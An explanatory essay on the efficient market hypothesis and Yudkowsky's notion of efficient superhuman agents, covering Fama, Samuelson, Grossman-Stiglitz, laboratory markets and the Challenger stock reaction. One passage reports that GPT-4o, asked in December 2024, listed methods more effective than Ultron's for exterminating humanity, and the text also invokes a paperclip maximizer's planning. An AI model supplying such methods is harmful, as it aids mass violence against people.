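# The Efficient Market Hypothesis as a Model for Superhuman Agents

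## What does it mean to call an agent efficient?

The efficient market hypothesis, a theory in financial economics, holds that the prices of company shares and similar assets already reflect a given body of information, so nobody who has only that information can predict which way the prices are wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and other writers on AI use the hypothesis as a model for a single AI system that predicts or acts better than any person.

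In Yudkowsky's standard example, people ask a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at every kind of thinking, how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. The answer will not be exactly right, since no instrument could weigh the Sun that finely, but no person can say beforehand whether it will be too high or too low. Suppose someone predicts that it will be about 10 percent too low, because hydrogen atoms are very light and the AI will probably overlook that. This prediction is hard to take seriously, because the AI knows how light hydrogen is. Whatever reasoning leads a person to expect a low guess, the AI can also do, and correct for, before it answers. Economists think of the price of a heavily traded share in much the same way.

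### Two definitions

The terms "epistemic efficiency" and "instrumental efficiency" come from *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). An agent is *epistemically efficient* if an observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. It is *instrumentally efficient* if an observer cannot name an action that would serve the agent's goals better, in expectation, than the one it chose. Both definitions are relative to a particular observer and domain, and neither concerns thrift or fairness.

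The definition of epistemic efficiency fits in one line:

E[ estimate − truth | I ] = 0

Here I is everything the observer knows, and E[ … | I ] is the average of the bracketed quantity over all cases in which the observer knows exactly I. The formula allows errors of any size. An agent that guesses 30 percent too high half the time and 30 percent too low the other half satisfies the formula, provided that nothing the observer knows distinguishes the high guesses from the low ones.

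The observer must know the estimate itself. Suppose an agent guesses too high for big stars and too low for small ones, so that its errors cancel over all stars. An observer who hasn't seen a particular guess can't tell which way it is wrong, but one who has seen it can correct it by lowering a big guess or raising a small one, so the agent is not efficient. Markets meet this requirement automatically because anyone who trades can see the price.

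The agent's average error is also a matter of fact, not of the observer's opinion. Someone who feels sure that General Motors stock will rise has not shown that the market underprices it.

Aswath Damodaran's textbook chapter *Market Efficiency* defines an efficient price in nearly the same terms, as an unbiased estimate of what the asset is truly worth. The errors can be large, but they bear no relation to anything an investor can observe. Shares that look cheap next to the company's profits, for instance, should be no likelier to be underpriced than shares that look expensive. (Economists distinguish three forms of the hypothesis, according to whether the information in question is past prices, everything public, or private knowledge as well.)

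Markets are a less useful example of instrumental efficiency because a price does not choose among plans, so the usual example is chess. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. Someone watching the older program might notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required, and could explain a given move by that habit. An ordinary player can find no such habit in the newer program, and can explain a move only by saying that it makes winning likely. If the move looks bad, the player has probably missed something. Instrumental efficiency is therefore also an absence of detectable bias, here in the agent's choices.

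### Efficient relative to whom?

Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is instrumentally efficient relative to most people, who won't find a better move than his by studying the board, but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that can find his mistakes. The example comes from *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They stress that efficiency takes much more than being somewhat better. A player who usually beats a friend still blunders sometimes, and the friend correctly recognizes the blunders. The gap has to be so wide that when the weaker player sees an apparent mistake, they doubt their own analysis instead of the move.

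An AI can therefore be superhuman without being efficient. *Relative ability*, a companion to the Arbital articles, ranks levels of skill and gives rough dates for when chess programs reached them. By 2006 the programs always beat humans. They became efficient only around 2016, in the sense that human advice added nothing to their play, and teams of a human and a machine began to lose to machines alone. In a rich enough domain, an AI might shock human masters with its play and still make the occasional move that they can see is wrong.

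The Arbital material is not entirely consistent about whether chess programs are efficient. The article that defines efficiency describes the programs of the time as efficient relative to an ordinary player but not relative to humanity, because a grandmaster with hours to think might still have found a better move. The inconsistency matters little for chess now, but it shows how much a judgment of efficiency depends on the choice of observer.

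Economists also treat efficiency as relative to the investor. In Damodaran's account, the New York Stock Exchange could be efficient with respect to the average investor and inefficient with respect to someone who pays lower taxes or trading costs. Yudkowsky has a different advantage in mind, which is knowing or understanding more, but investors can sometimes have that too. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the 2025 supplement, mentions Warren Buffett, who made twelve billion dollars in six years from a stake in Bank of America. But this was one company among a great many. Someone who knew better than the market about most shares, most of the time, would become extraordinarily rich very quickly, and nobody does.

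An efficiency claim also needs to specify its domain just as carefully. Arbital's claim about markets is only that nobody can reliably predict, a month ahead, 10 percent moves in the prices of stocks in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It doesn't cover prices over a decade or prices of things that are rarely traded.

### Where the comparison comes from and what it is for

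Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote for Arbital from about 2015 to 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a reading guide from the team behind the web forum LessWrong. In November, MIRI (2017) announced Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which extends the idea of an efficient market to other parts of society. The book reverses the comparison, using the AI's guess about the Sun to explain to lay readers what economists mean by an efficient price. The 2025 supplement proposes the name "relative efficiency" for the general idea and argues that computer science textbooks should teach it.

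They want the idea taught because it rules out a common kind of forecast, in which an advanced AI fails by missing something obvious. Arbital's version of the argument uses the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Someone forecasts that it will follow plan X. A listener thinks for five minutes and comes up with plan Y, which yields more paperclips. The listener should then expect the AI not to follow X. If it does follow X, either Y had a hidden flaw or X was better than it looked. The listener still can't conclude that the AI will follow Y, because it may have found something better than both.

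In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI named Ultron tries to exterminate humanity by attaching rockets to a city, lifting it and dropping it like a meteor. According to the supplement, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's public chatbots, gave a long list of more effective methods when asked in December 2024. Ultron is not very intelligent if it overlooks methods that GPT-4o could point out.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, since people mostly worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways and not in others. The reply defends the idea as plausible for a powerful enough mind and useful in debate, but grants that it "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered." This seems right. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* likewise treats efficiency relative to human civilization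 as sufficient, but not necessary, for an AI to anticipate any tactic that a human has thought of. Rejecting the Ultron forecast only requires assuming that the AI notices one glaring alternative, which an AI about as good as a very capable person would probably do. It takes a much stronger assumption, that the AI has no blind spots anywhere in the domain, to conclude that no human will ever spot any of its mistakes. People who invoke efficiency sometimes slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

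### Some financial vocabulary

A *share* is a part of a company. Someone who owns one of a million shares owns a millionth of the company and receives a millionth of whatever it pays its owners. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* therefore equates a share's underlying value with the value today of all the cash its owner can expect from it. The *return* is the gain or loss over some period as a fraction of the starting price. A share that costs $100 in January, pays out $2 during the year and sells for $105 in December has returned 7 percent.

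*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a share has a 75 percent chance of rising by $1 tomorrow and a 25 percent chance of falling by $3, the expected change is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. A trader who correctly predicts that this share will probably rise still can't make money on average by betting on it. This is one reason the hypothesis is compatible with the stock market going up on most days, as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out. Likewise, the "direction" of an error in the definition of epistemic efficiency has to mean its direction on average.

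Most investors dislike risk and want payment for bearing it. If a safe government bond pays 3 percent a year, and people will hold a risky share only when they can expect 8 percent, the extra 5 points are the *risk premium*. An efficiently priced share therefore has an expected return above zero, and the formula for a market becomes:

E[ return | I ] = safe return + risk premium

*Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* assumes risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected returns and so demand no risk premium. Real traders also care about risk, so if a share steadily gains, the market may have underpriced it, or the gain may just be the premium investors charge for the risk. An AI's estimate of the amount of hydrogen in the Sun contains no such premium, which makes it easier to judge than a price in this respect. If the AI's estimates are consistently too high or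 too low, they are biased.

*Arbitrage*, in the strict sense, means making a riskless profit from a difference between two prices for the same thing. If a share sells for $100 in New York and $101 in London, a trader can buy it in New York, sell it in London at the same moment and keep the dollar. Buying raises the New York price and selling lowers the London price, so the opportunity soon disappears. People also use the word more loosely for any trading on a mispricing.

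A trader who does not own a share needs a *short sale* to profit from a price that is too high. The trader borrows the share, sells it for $100, buys it back later for $80, returns it and keeps the $20, less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $150 instead, the trader loses $50.

*Liquidity* is the ease of trading something quickly without moving its price. An investor can sell a thousand shares in a giant company within seconds at roughly the quoted price, while selling a house takes months. Illiquid assets are expensive to trade, and Damodaran notes this about low-priced shares that few people trade. A share that costs $1.00 to buy and resells for $0.95 has to rise by more than 5 percent before its owner breaks even, so a smaller mispricing can persist.

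### What a single AI would have to share

Three features of markets bear on whether an AI's estimates could be efficient in the way that prices are. The first is that a price combines the knowledge of many people. The second is arbitrage, which lets traders profit from correcting errors. In an example from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario and Nintendo's shares sell for a dollar. The first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, and its buying would push the price up. The third is that economists report unpredictable returns once traders have acted on what they know. A single AI has no crowd of rival traders, and nobody profits from correcting its guess about the Sun, so if its errors are also unpredictable, there must be some other reason.

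## What does the efficient market hypothesis claim?

Economists noticed that prices move unpredictably before they had a theory to explain it. In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall studied weekly changes in nineteen indices of share prices and in the prices of cotton and wheat. He wrote that each series looked almost as if a "Demon of Chance" drew a random number once a week and added it to the price. Eugene Fama recounts this history in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) and gives the standard definition of an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information.

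Fama adds that nobody can test this definition as it stands, because a test has to specify which information the price should reflect and what return investors would expect if the price reflected it.

### Three bodies of information

The weak form of the hypothesis concerns only past prices. If it is true, nobody can profit from studying price charts. Economists have tested, for example, the rule of buying a share once it has risen 5 percent from a low, then selling it and going short once it has fallen 5 percent from a high. In a weak-form efficient market, following this rule earns no more on average than buying the share and keeping it.

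Under the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, including company accounts, economic forecasts and the news. If it is true, reading annual reports to find underpriced companies is a waste of effort. Econlib points out that anyone can look up past prices at almost no cost, whereas working out what accounts imply takes a lot of analysis. The semi-strong form therefore assumes much more than the weak form about how well traders think.

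The strong form adds private information, so even a director who knows of a coming merger could not profit from it. Fama already had evidence against this in 1970. On the New York Stock Exchange, dealers called specialists each kept a private list of unfilled orders for a share, and on 83 percent of their sales they received more than their last purchase price. Fama found no important evidence against the other two forms, but he called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true.

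A market that is semi-strong efficient must also be weak-form efficient, because past prices are public. The reverse doesn't hold.

### Why a good estimate moves unpredictably

Paul Samuelson gave the theoretical explanation in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. The easiest case is a futures contract, in which two people agree today on a price for wheat to be delivered later. Let X be the market price of wheat on the delivery date, P₁ today's futures price and P₂ tomorrow's. Let I₁ and I₂ be what traders know today and tomorrow.

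1. Assume that today's price is the expected value of X given today's information: P₁ = E[ X | I₁ ].
2. Assume the same of tomorrow's price: P₂ = E[ X | I₂ ]. Traders forget nothing overnight, so I₂ contains everything in I₁.
3. The price that traders expect today for tomorrow is then E[ P₂ | I₁ ] = E[ E[ X | I₂ ] | I₁ ].
4. The average of tomorrow's possible best estimates, weighted by their probabilities today, is today's best estimate. The right-hand side is therefore E[ X | I₁ ], which is P₁.

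It follows that E[ P₂ − P₁ | I₁ ] = 0. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*. The result depends mainly on step 4, because if traders expected their estimate to be higher tomorrow, they would already have a reason to raise it today.

Suppose wheat will cost $10 a bushel if there is a drought and $5 if there isn't, and the chance of a drought is 30 percent. The futures price is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = $6.50. Tomorrow the weather service will publish a forecast. There is a 40 percent chance that the forecast will be dry, which would raise the probability of drought to 60 percent and the price to $8. Otherwise the probability will fall to 10 percent and the price to $5.50. Everyone knows beforehand that the price will either jump by 23 percent or drop by 15 percent. But the expected price is still 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5.50 = $6.50, so nobody can profit on average by betting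 on the change.

A sudden crash is therefore evidence against the hypothesis only if someone could have predicted it. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, complain that people who cite the crash of 2008 as a refutation don't know what economists mean by "efficient." The economist Burton Malkiel, quoted in *The Efficient Market Conjecture* (Campos Dias de Sousa and Howden, 2015), says that prices are always wrong but nobody knows for sure whether they are too high or too low. Yudkowsky says something very similar about the AI's estimate of the Sun.

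Samuelson's proof applies to any series of estimates that are correct expectations given the information at the time. The series could be an AI's successive estimates of how much hydrogen is in the Sun, because the proof doesn't involve buying or selling. But the proof assumes that the estimates are correct expectations, and doesn't explain how a market or an AI would come to produce them.

Daily price changes that average zero also don't prove that a price is the best estimate. A futures price that is always 10 percent above the best estimate would have such changes too, and the bias would show only on the delivery date, when the price falls to that of actual wheat. Shares have no delivery date to reveal such a bias. *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (Fama, 1991) describes an argument of this kind by Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers. Suppose a share worth $100 has drifted up to $130 and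 loses a thousandth of the excess each day. The expected fall is 3 cents a day, which nobody would notice among ordinary movements of a dollar or more, yet over three years about half of the excess disappears. Economists searched for slow reversals like this but couldn't settle whether they occur, partly because even sixty years of data contain only twelve separate five-year periods.

An AI's estimates may likewise be biased even if nobody can predict how it will revise them. To find out, one has to compare the estimates with the truth.

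### Risk premiums and random walks

Because shares carry a risk premium, their expected gain is usually above zero. Samuelson allowed for this by replacing the expected gain of zero with a constant average percentage gain. Nobody can predict whether a share will earn more or less, on average, than its required return, which is the safe return plus the risk premium. Fama calls this a "fair game." In a fair game, no trading rule based on I earns more, on average, than the required return on its holdings.

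An efficient price doesn't have to follow a *random walk*, although people often say that it does. In a random walk, every change is independent of the earlier ones and comes from the same probability distribution. The price of wheat in the example doesn't follow one, because traders know that it will move much more on the day of the forecast than on the day before. Real share prices don't either. Fama reports that large daily changes tend to follow other large changes, although their direction seems random. He suggests that traders can't always evaluate important news precisely at first, so they sometimes overreact and sometimes underreact. The market is still efficient as long as neither mistake is more likely on average. Similarly, an observer might know that an AI is less accurate about some stars than others without being able to predict the direction of its errors.

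Samuelson proved only that prices are a martingale, and he didn't believe that they follow a random walk. In *Samuelson Interview* (2018), a conversation with the economist Robert Merton, he says that if they really did, the pea in his hand would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac.

### Patterns too small to pay for

By 1991 Fama was calling the literal version of the hypothesis "surely false," because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had argued that prices can reflect all information only if those costs are zero. Fama thought a version from Michael Jensen (1978) made more economic sense, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it earned.

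Fama's earlier data on the thirty companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, mostly from 1957 to 1962, show how much difference this makes. The average correlation between one day's price change and the next was 0.026. If a share moved exactly 1 percent up or down each day, that correlation would mean it repeated the previous day's direction 51.3 percent of the time. A trader who always bet on a repeat would gain 0.026 percent a day on average, but would have to reverse the position on nearly half of all days. Even members of the exchange paid about 0.1 percent in fees for a purchase and sale combined, which comes to 0.049 percent a day, so the trader would lose money even though the pattern is real.

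Fama and Marshall Blume got the same result from actual prices. They tested buying and selling rules like the one above. Before members' fees, rules triggered by moves of 0.5 to 1.5 percent beat holding the shares, but the fees erased that advantage.

This market was efficient in Jensen's sense, although its prices did not fully reflect even their own history. Unlike Jensen's definition, Yudkowsky's makes no allowance for costs. If a person can predict that an AI's estimates are a hundredth of a percent too high, the AI is not efficient relative to that person, even if nobody would bother to correct the estimates.

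### Mispriced, or just risky?

Fama regards costs as a lesser difficulty than the *joint hypothesis problem*. To show that a return is too high, an economist needs a model of how high it should be. If returns don't fit the model, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong.

Suppose a share sells for $95 and will be worth either $120 after a boom or $80 after a slump, with equal probability. (Ignore interest.) Investors may know the odds, expect $100, and want $5 for bearing the risk. Or they may not mind risk but wrongly believe that the chance of a boom is only 37.5 percent, which also gives a price of $95 (0.375 × 120 + 0.625 × 80). In both cases the buyer makes $5 on average. The market is efficient in the first case and not in the second, but an economist who sees only prices and payoffs can't tell which it is. As Cochrane and Moskowitz point out, the formula for a price always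 multiplies each probability by a discount for risk, so nobody can infer one without assuming something about the other.

The best-known real case is small companies. In 1981 Rolf Banz reported that their shares had earned more than predicted by the standard model of the time, which measures a share's risk by how strongly it moves with the whole market. Investors may have underpriced these companies. But K. C. Chan and Nai-fu Chen argued that many small companies are in trouble and might not survive a recession, a risk that the model leaves out. A model with up to fifteen sources of risk failed to explain the extra return. Another model, based on business conditions, seemed to explain it, but its results depended on which assets were tested. According to Fama, economists usually blamed the standard model, because small companies kept earning high returns long after anyone could see that they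 were small. He admits that the tests can't rule out lasting mispricing.

Risk can also be missing from a trader's past returns. Arbital gives the example of a trader who makes steady money by selling options, which are contracts that give the buyer the right to trade at a fixed price later. The rare disaster that wipes out all the profits may not have happened yet, so the steady profits don't necessarily refute the hypothesis.

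Campos Dias de Sousa and Howden conclude that no evidence could refute the hypothesis, and that it should be called a conjecture. Fama agrees that efficiency can't be tested on its own, but thinks the research has been worthwhile because of what it has taught economists about returns. Cochrane and Moskowitz say that anyone who calls a price irrational should at least state which models of risk are plausible and show that none of them explains it. That is reasonable, but defenders of efficiency who attribute an unexpected return to risk should likewise say what the risk is and measure it.

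### Event studies

The joint hypothesis problem matters much less over a few days than over several years. If a model's estimate of the normal daily return is off by 0.02 percentage points, the error adds up to 0.06 points in three days but about 15 points in three years. Economists exploit this in *event studies*, which measure how prices respond to a particular kind of news.

To study takeovers, for example, a researcher collects many of them and lines up the target companies' share prices by announcement date. The researcher subtracts a normal return for each day and averages what is left, so that unrelated news about individual companies mostly cancels out. If the market is efficient, the average should jump when the news comes out and then stay level. If it keeps rising, investors reacted too weakly, and if it falls back, they reacted too strongly.

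Fama reports that target companies gain more than 15 percent on average in the three days around a takeover announcement. An ordinary day's return is about 0.04 percent, so no plausible correction to the model could explain the jump. In most studies with daily data, prices seem to adjust within a day. This is why Fama considers event studies the most direct evidence about efficiency, and most of that evidence supports it. He and three colleagues published the first event study, on stock splits, in 1969. By his account, their main aim was to show that a new database of share prices was useful and deserved more funding.

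Cochrane notes in an article for Chicago Booth that event studies can also provide evidence against the hypothesis. Prices jump when inside information comes out, so they can't have fully reflected it before.

Fama himself points out that an average can hide overreactions to some announcements and underreactions to others, and that returns vary more between companies around the time of news. If investors could tell the two kinds apart in advance, they could profit, and the market would be inefficient even though the average looked right. Similarly, Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas found that part of the price response to announcements of quarterly profits was predictable from the profits of the previous four quarters, especially for small companies whose profits had changed a great deal. A test that averages an AI's errors could miss them in the same way, as with the agent that guesses too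 high for big stars and too low for small ones.

### Efficient for any mind, or only for ours?

Fama's definition refers to information but doesn't specify who interprets it. This makes little difference when the traders are people, but a superintelligence could probably infer much more from the same public data.

Suppose a superhuman agent had traded the shares of a single large company from 2010 to 2020, using only information that was public at the time. It would very likely have earned far more than 20 percent a year, which is more than any plausible required return on such a share. It would only have needed to be right slightly more than half the time. If a share moves 1 percent up or down each day, a trader who guesses the direction correctly 55 percent of the time gains an average of 0.1 percent a day, or about 28 percent a year before costs. If the agent could have earned such returns,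 public information implied something the price did not reflect, and the market was inefficient in Fama's absolute sense, although no human could have known it.

It is less certain that this refutes weak-form efficiency too, though some people think it does. An AI that profits by reading patents and company accounts refutes only the semi-strong form. To refute the weak form, it would have to profit from past prices alone. It could probably find patterns that people have missed in the price records of thousands of assets, but these might be too faint to trade on profitably.

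A defender of Fama could appeal to Jensen's version and count the cost of building the superintelligence as a cost of acting on the information. On that view, the market was efficient in 2015 because nobody could have built one at any price. But then whether a market is efficient depends on who is trading and with what tools, which is most of what Yudkowsky means by calling efficiency relative. Fama hints at the same idea in his 1970 review, where he says that disagreement among investors is not a sign of inefficiency unless some of them can consistently evaluate information better than the market does. Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, makes the comparison explicit, saying that the information in a price is of high quality relative to what individual participants have.

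In the absolute reading, no trading rule that uses the information can beat the required return, while the relative reading applies only to rules that the observer could find and carry out. For Yudkowsky's purpose, the formula for epistemic efficiency, E[ estimate − truth | I ] = 0, should likewise cover only patterns that the observer is able to find. Taken literally, it fails if there is any pattern in what the observer knows, including one that only a superintelligence could detect.

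The relative reading can be true of real markets even if a superintelligence would make a fortune in them. It also suits a single AI, because it concerns only whether a person can improve on the AI's estimates, which makes sense without any trading.

A market can be efficient relative to humans even if its prices are very far from the best estimates that any mind could derive from public data. If prices were that good, markets would be efficient in an absolute sense, and people could learn the answer to a hard scientific question by setting up a market on it. An investor who can correct neither the stock market's estimate of a company's value nor a superintelligence's must treat both as efficient, even though one may be far more accurate than the other.

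## How do prices come to reflect what many traders know?

The price of a share can draw on more knowledge than any one investor has. Hayek (1945) gave the classic account of how prices do this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, although he was arguing against central planning and writing about the prices of goods, not shares. He wrote that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are about to come up for sale. A planning office would have to work from statistics, which lump together things whose differences in location and quality may matter for a decision.

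Hayek asks us to suppose that a tin mine closes, or that someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price of tin goes up, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. The substitutes then become more expensive, and the people who use those economize too. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to. Hayek thought it just conceivable that a single mind with all the facts could have arrived at the same result, but nobody has all the facts. He also granted that the adjustments are probably never perfect.

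### One trader with a signal

Suppose a share will be worth $120 if a company's new factory works and $80 if it doesn't. Most people think the odds are even, so the share trades at $100, leaving risk premiums aside. An analyst visits the factory and comes away 90 percent sure that it works, so she values the share at $116.

She buys at $100 and expects to gain $16 a share. When she has bought from everyone willing to sell at that price, she has to offer $102 and then $105, and her expected gain on each further share falls to $14 and then $11. Every purchase also adds to her risk, because she could be wrong about the factory. At perhaps $112, another share isn't worth the risk and she stops. The price has moved three quarters of the way to her estimate of $116, though she has told nobody what she saw.

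Other traders can speed this up. A dealer who notices a run of large buy orders will suspect that the buyer knows something, and will ask a higher price before selling again. Bad news lowers prices in the same way, through sales and short sales.

### Traders who are right get richer

The analyst's influence on the price depends on her wealth, which depends partly on how well her earlier bets turned out. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) analyzes this effect in a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. Each trader in the model follows the Kelly rule, betting the fraction of her wealth that would make it grow fastest in the long run if her beliefs were correct. The price then equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

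Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each. Ann thinks an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and Ben thinks 40 percent, so the price is 60 cents. The rule tells Ann to bet half her money on the event and Ben to bet a third of his against it. If it happens, Ann's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.6, to $133, and Ben's by 0.4/0.6, to $67. If they disagree in the same way about a second event, the price will be 67 cents, because Ann's opinion now counts twice as much as Ben's. If the first event had not happened, Ben would have had $150 and Ann $50, and the second price would have been 50 cents.

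The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If someone at first thought Ann's and Ben's models of the world were equally likely to be right, they would give Ann's model a probability of two thirds after the first event.

The result depends on how people bet. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Charles Manski showed that if traders don't mind risk, the price only loosely limits what their average belief could be. If they all stake everything they have, a price of 60 cents means only that 60 percent of the money belongs to people who think the event is more than 60 percent likely. The average belief across all traders could be anything from 36 to 84 percent. Real traders also get money from salaries, inheritances and clients, so their wealth is only a rough measure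 of how often they have been right.

### Putting clues together

Even a perfectly weighted average of opinions can waste information. Suppose X, Y and Z are equally likely at first, and the truth is X. Half the traders know that it isn't Y, and the other half know that it isn't Z. Each trader gives X a probability of 50 percent, so the average is also 50 percent, even though together they know that it is X. To get the price right, they have to infer what the others know from how they trade.

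Plott and Sunder (1983), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested whether people can do this. They ran eleven markets, mostly with twelve students each, and gave the students clues of this kind. In one type of market, a certificate paid its holder 50, 240 or 490 "francs," which the students later exchanged for real money.

If the three values are equally likely, a trader who knows only that the value isn't 240 expects 270 francs. One who knows that it isn't 490 expects 145, and one who knows that it isn't 50 expects 365. So if nobody will pay more than 270, nobody can have the clue "not 50," and the certificate must be worth 50.

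In one of these markets the true values in the last five rounds were 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490. The average prices were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489. The students had needed practice to get this close. The first time the value was 50, they paid an average of 100.

Prices were much less accurate when a single certificate paid different amounts to different traders. Other traders couldn't tell whether a high bid came from someone with a good clue or from someone who would receive a bigger payment. When Plott and Sunder gave such traders a separate certificate for each of X, Y and Z, prices became accurate again.

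The successes came from only five markets, and they have not replicated well. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated each market four times, with 144 students in all (*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, 2019). In one market, a certificate should have sold for 230 francs whenever X was true. The last time X was true, the certificate's average price was 215 in the original experiment and 98 in the repetitions. Overall, assuming that traders pool their clues predicted prices no better than assuming that they use only their own.

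Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, then tried markets with a separate certificate for each outcome and the same payments for everyone, as in many real prediction markets. These markets did combine the clues reliably. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, used the same kind of certificates and payments but put the two groups of informed traders in separate markets, connected only by people without clues who could trade in both. Prices still came to reveal the true outcome once the traders had some experience.

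AI traders seem to have similar limits. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave large language models private clues and let them trade in a prediction market. Most markets combined the clues well in easy cases, but they did worse when the models had to reason more than two levels deep about what the others knew. Three months later, newer models did better in all but the hardest case. In that case, the older models' prices had often given a high probability to the wrong outcome, while the newer models' prices were near 50 percent.

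Traders can combine facts that none of them has alone, but only if they can tell why the others are buying.

### The Challenger accident

Laboratory markets lack large stakes and professional traders. The stock market had both on January 28, 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 in the morning. Four large companies had worked on the shuttle. Lockheed managed ground support, Rockwell built the shuttle and its main engines, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. That June, a presidential commission concluded that seals in the boosters had failed in the cold.

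*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructs the trading from exchange records. News of the explosion reached the exchange floor at 11:47. By 11:52 so many people were trying to sell Morton Thiokol stock that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in it. The other three stocks fell by 5 to 9 percent within half an hour and then partly recovered.

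| Company | Return on the day | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −11.9% | 18.2% |
| Martin Marietta | −3.3% | 11.0% |
| Rockwell | −2.5% | 11.9% |
| Lockheed | −2.1% | 8.5% |

Morton Thiokol depended most on NASA, so its shares should have fallen furthest even if nobody had any idea what caused the Challenger explosion. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this dependence accounts for a fall of about 4.5 percent. The rest of the fall seems to reflect traders blaming the company, on a day when the press had no good explanation. The next morning's *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta made.

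Maloney and Mulherin couldn't identify a single informed trader. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had advised against launching that morning because of the cold, but the official records show no sales by the company's insiders that day. But junior engineers don't have to report their trades, and dealers on the exchange floor may have telephoned people who understood rockets.

The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A random guess among the four companies would be right a quarter of the time, and economists might not have written about an accident if the wrong company's shares had fallen. However, a 1989 study by Mitchell and Maloney did find that traders were good at detecting fault after airline crashes. Maloney and Mulherin also point out that the shares lost about $200 million in value, close to what the accident eventually cost the company. But nearly three quarters of that cost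 is their estimate of the profit from a later contract that the company chose not to bid on, so the match in dollars is less impressive than the speed of the reaction.

### Who pays for the information?

The analyst spent time and money visiting the factory, and she can recover them only by buying shares for less than she thinks they are worth. If the price had jumped to $116 before she could buy any, the visit would have been a waste. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem to show how much information a price can contain.

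1. A share will pay θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ in advance by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε. The quality of the information, n, is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. With n = 1, research can reveal half of the uncertainty.
2. Informed traders buy (θ − RP) / (a × variance of ε) shares each. P is the price, R is what a dollar in a safe asset grows to, and a measures how much the trader dislikes risk. They therefore buy more when the share looks cheaper, and less when they are more cautious or less certain.
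3. Uninformed traders see only the price. They know from experience how prices relate to later payments, and use this to make the best guess they can.
4. The supply of shares varies at random, and uninformed traders can't observe it. Some owners may have to sell to pay for a house, for example. A high price can therefore mean either that θ is high or that few people happen to be selling.

Because of the fourth assumption, uninformed traders can infer θ plus some noise from the price. When more traders pay for the information, their trading moves the price more, and the noise matters less. Let r be the correlation between the price and θ, so that r² is the share of the variation in θ that someone can infer from the price.

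An informed trader still faces the variance of ε. An uninformed one faces that plus the part of θ that the price doesn't reveal, which is (1 − r²) times the variance of θ. The uninformed trader's uncertainty is therefore larger by a factor of 1 + n(1 − r²). Grossman and Stiglitz prove that paying c is exactly worth it when this factor equals e^(2ac). If it is larger, more people buy the information and the price becomes more informative. If it is smaller, some stop buying. The market settles where the two are equal:

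1 − r² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

For example, traders who would each pay about $10 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses them $200 have an a of about 0.0005 per dollar. If the information costs $100, ac = 0.05. With n = 1, the right-hand side is e^0.1 − 1 = 0.105, and r² is about 0.895, so the price reveals nearly 90 percent of what research could uncover. If the cost halves to $50, ac = 0.025 and r² rises to about 0.949. The number of informed traders rises by 47 percent, and the part of θ missing from the price falls by about half.

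The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. If the random variation in supply doubles, traders can more easily profit from information without revealing it, so twice as many people pay for it and the price ends up exactly as informative as before.

Without noise, the model has no equilibrium. If some traders pay for the information, their trading makes the price reveal θ exactly, so each of them could save c by reading θ off the price like everyone else, and they all stop paying. But once nobody pays, the price no longer reflects θ, and the information is worth paying for again (with n = 1, as long as ac is below about 0.35). Prices can therefore reflect everything only if information is free.

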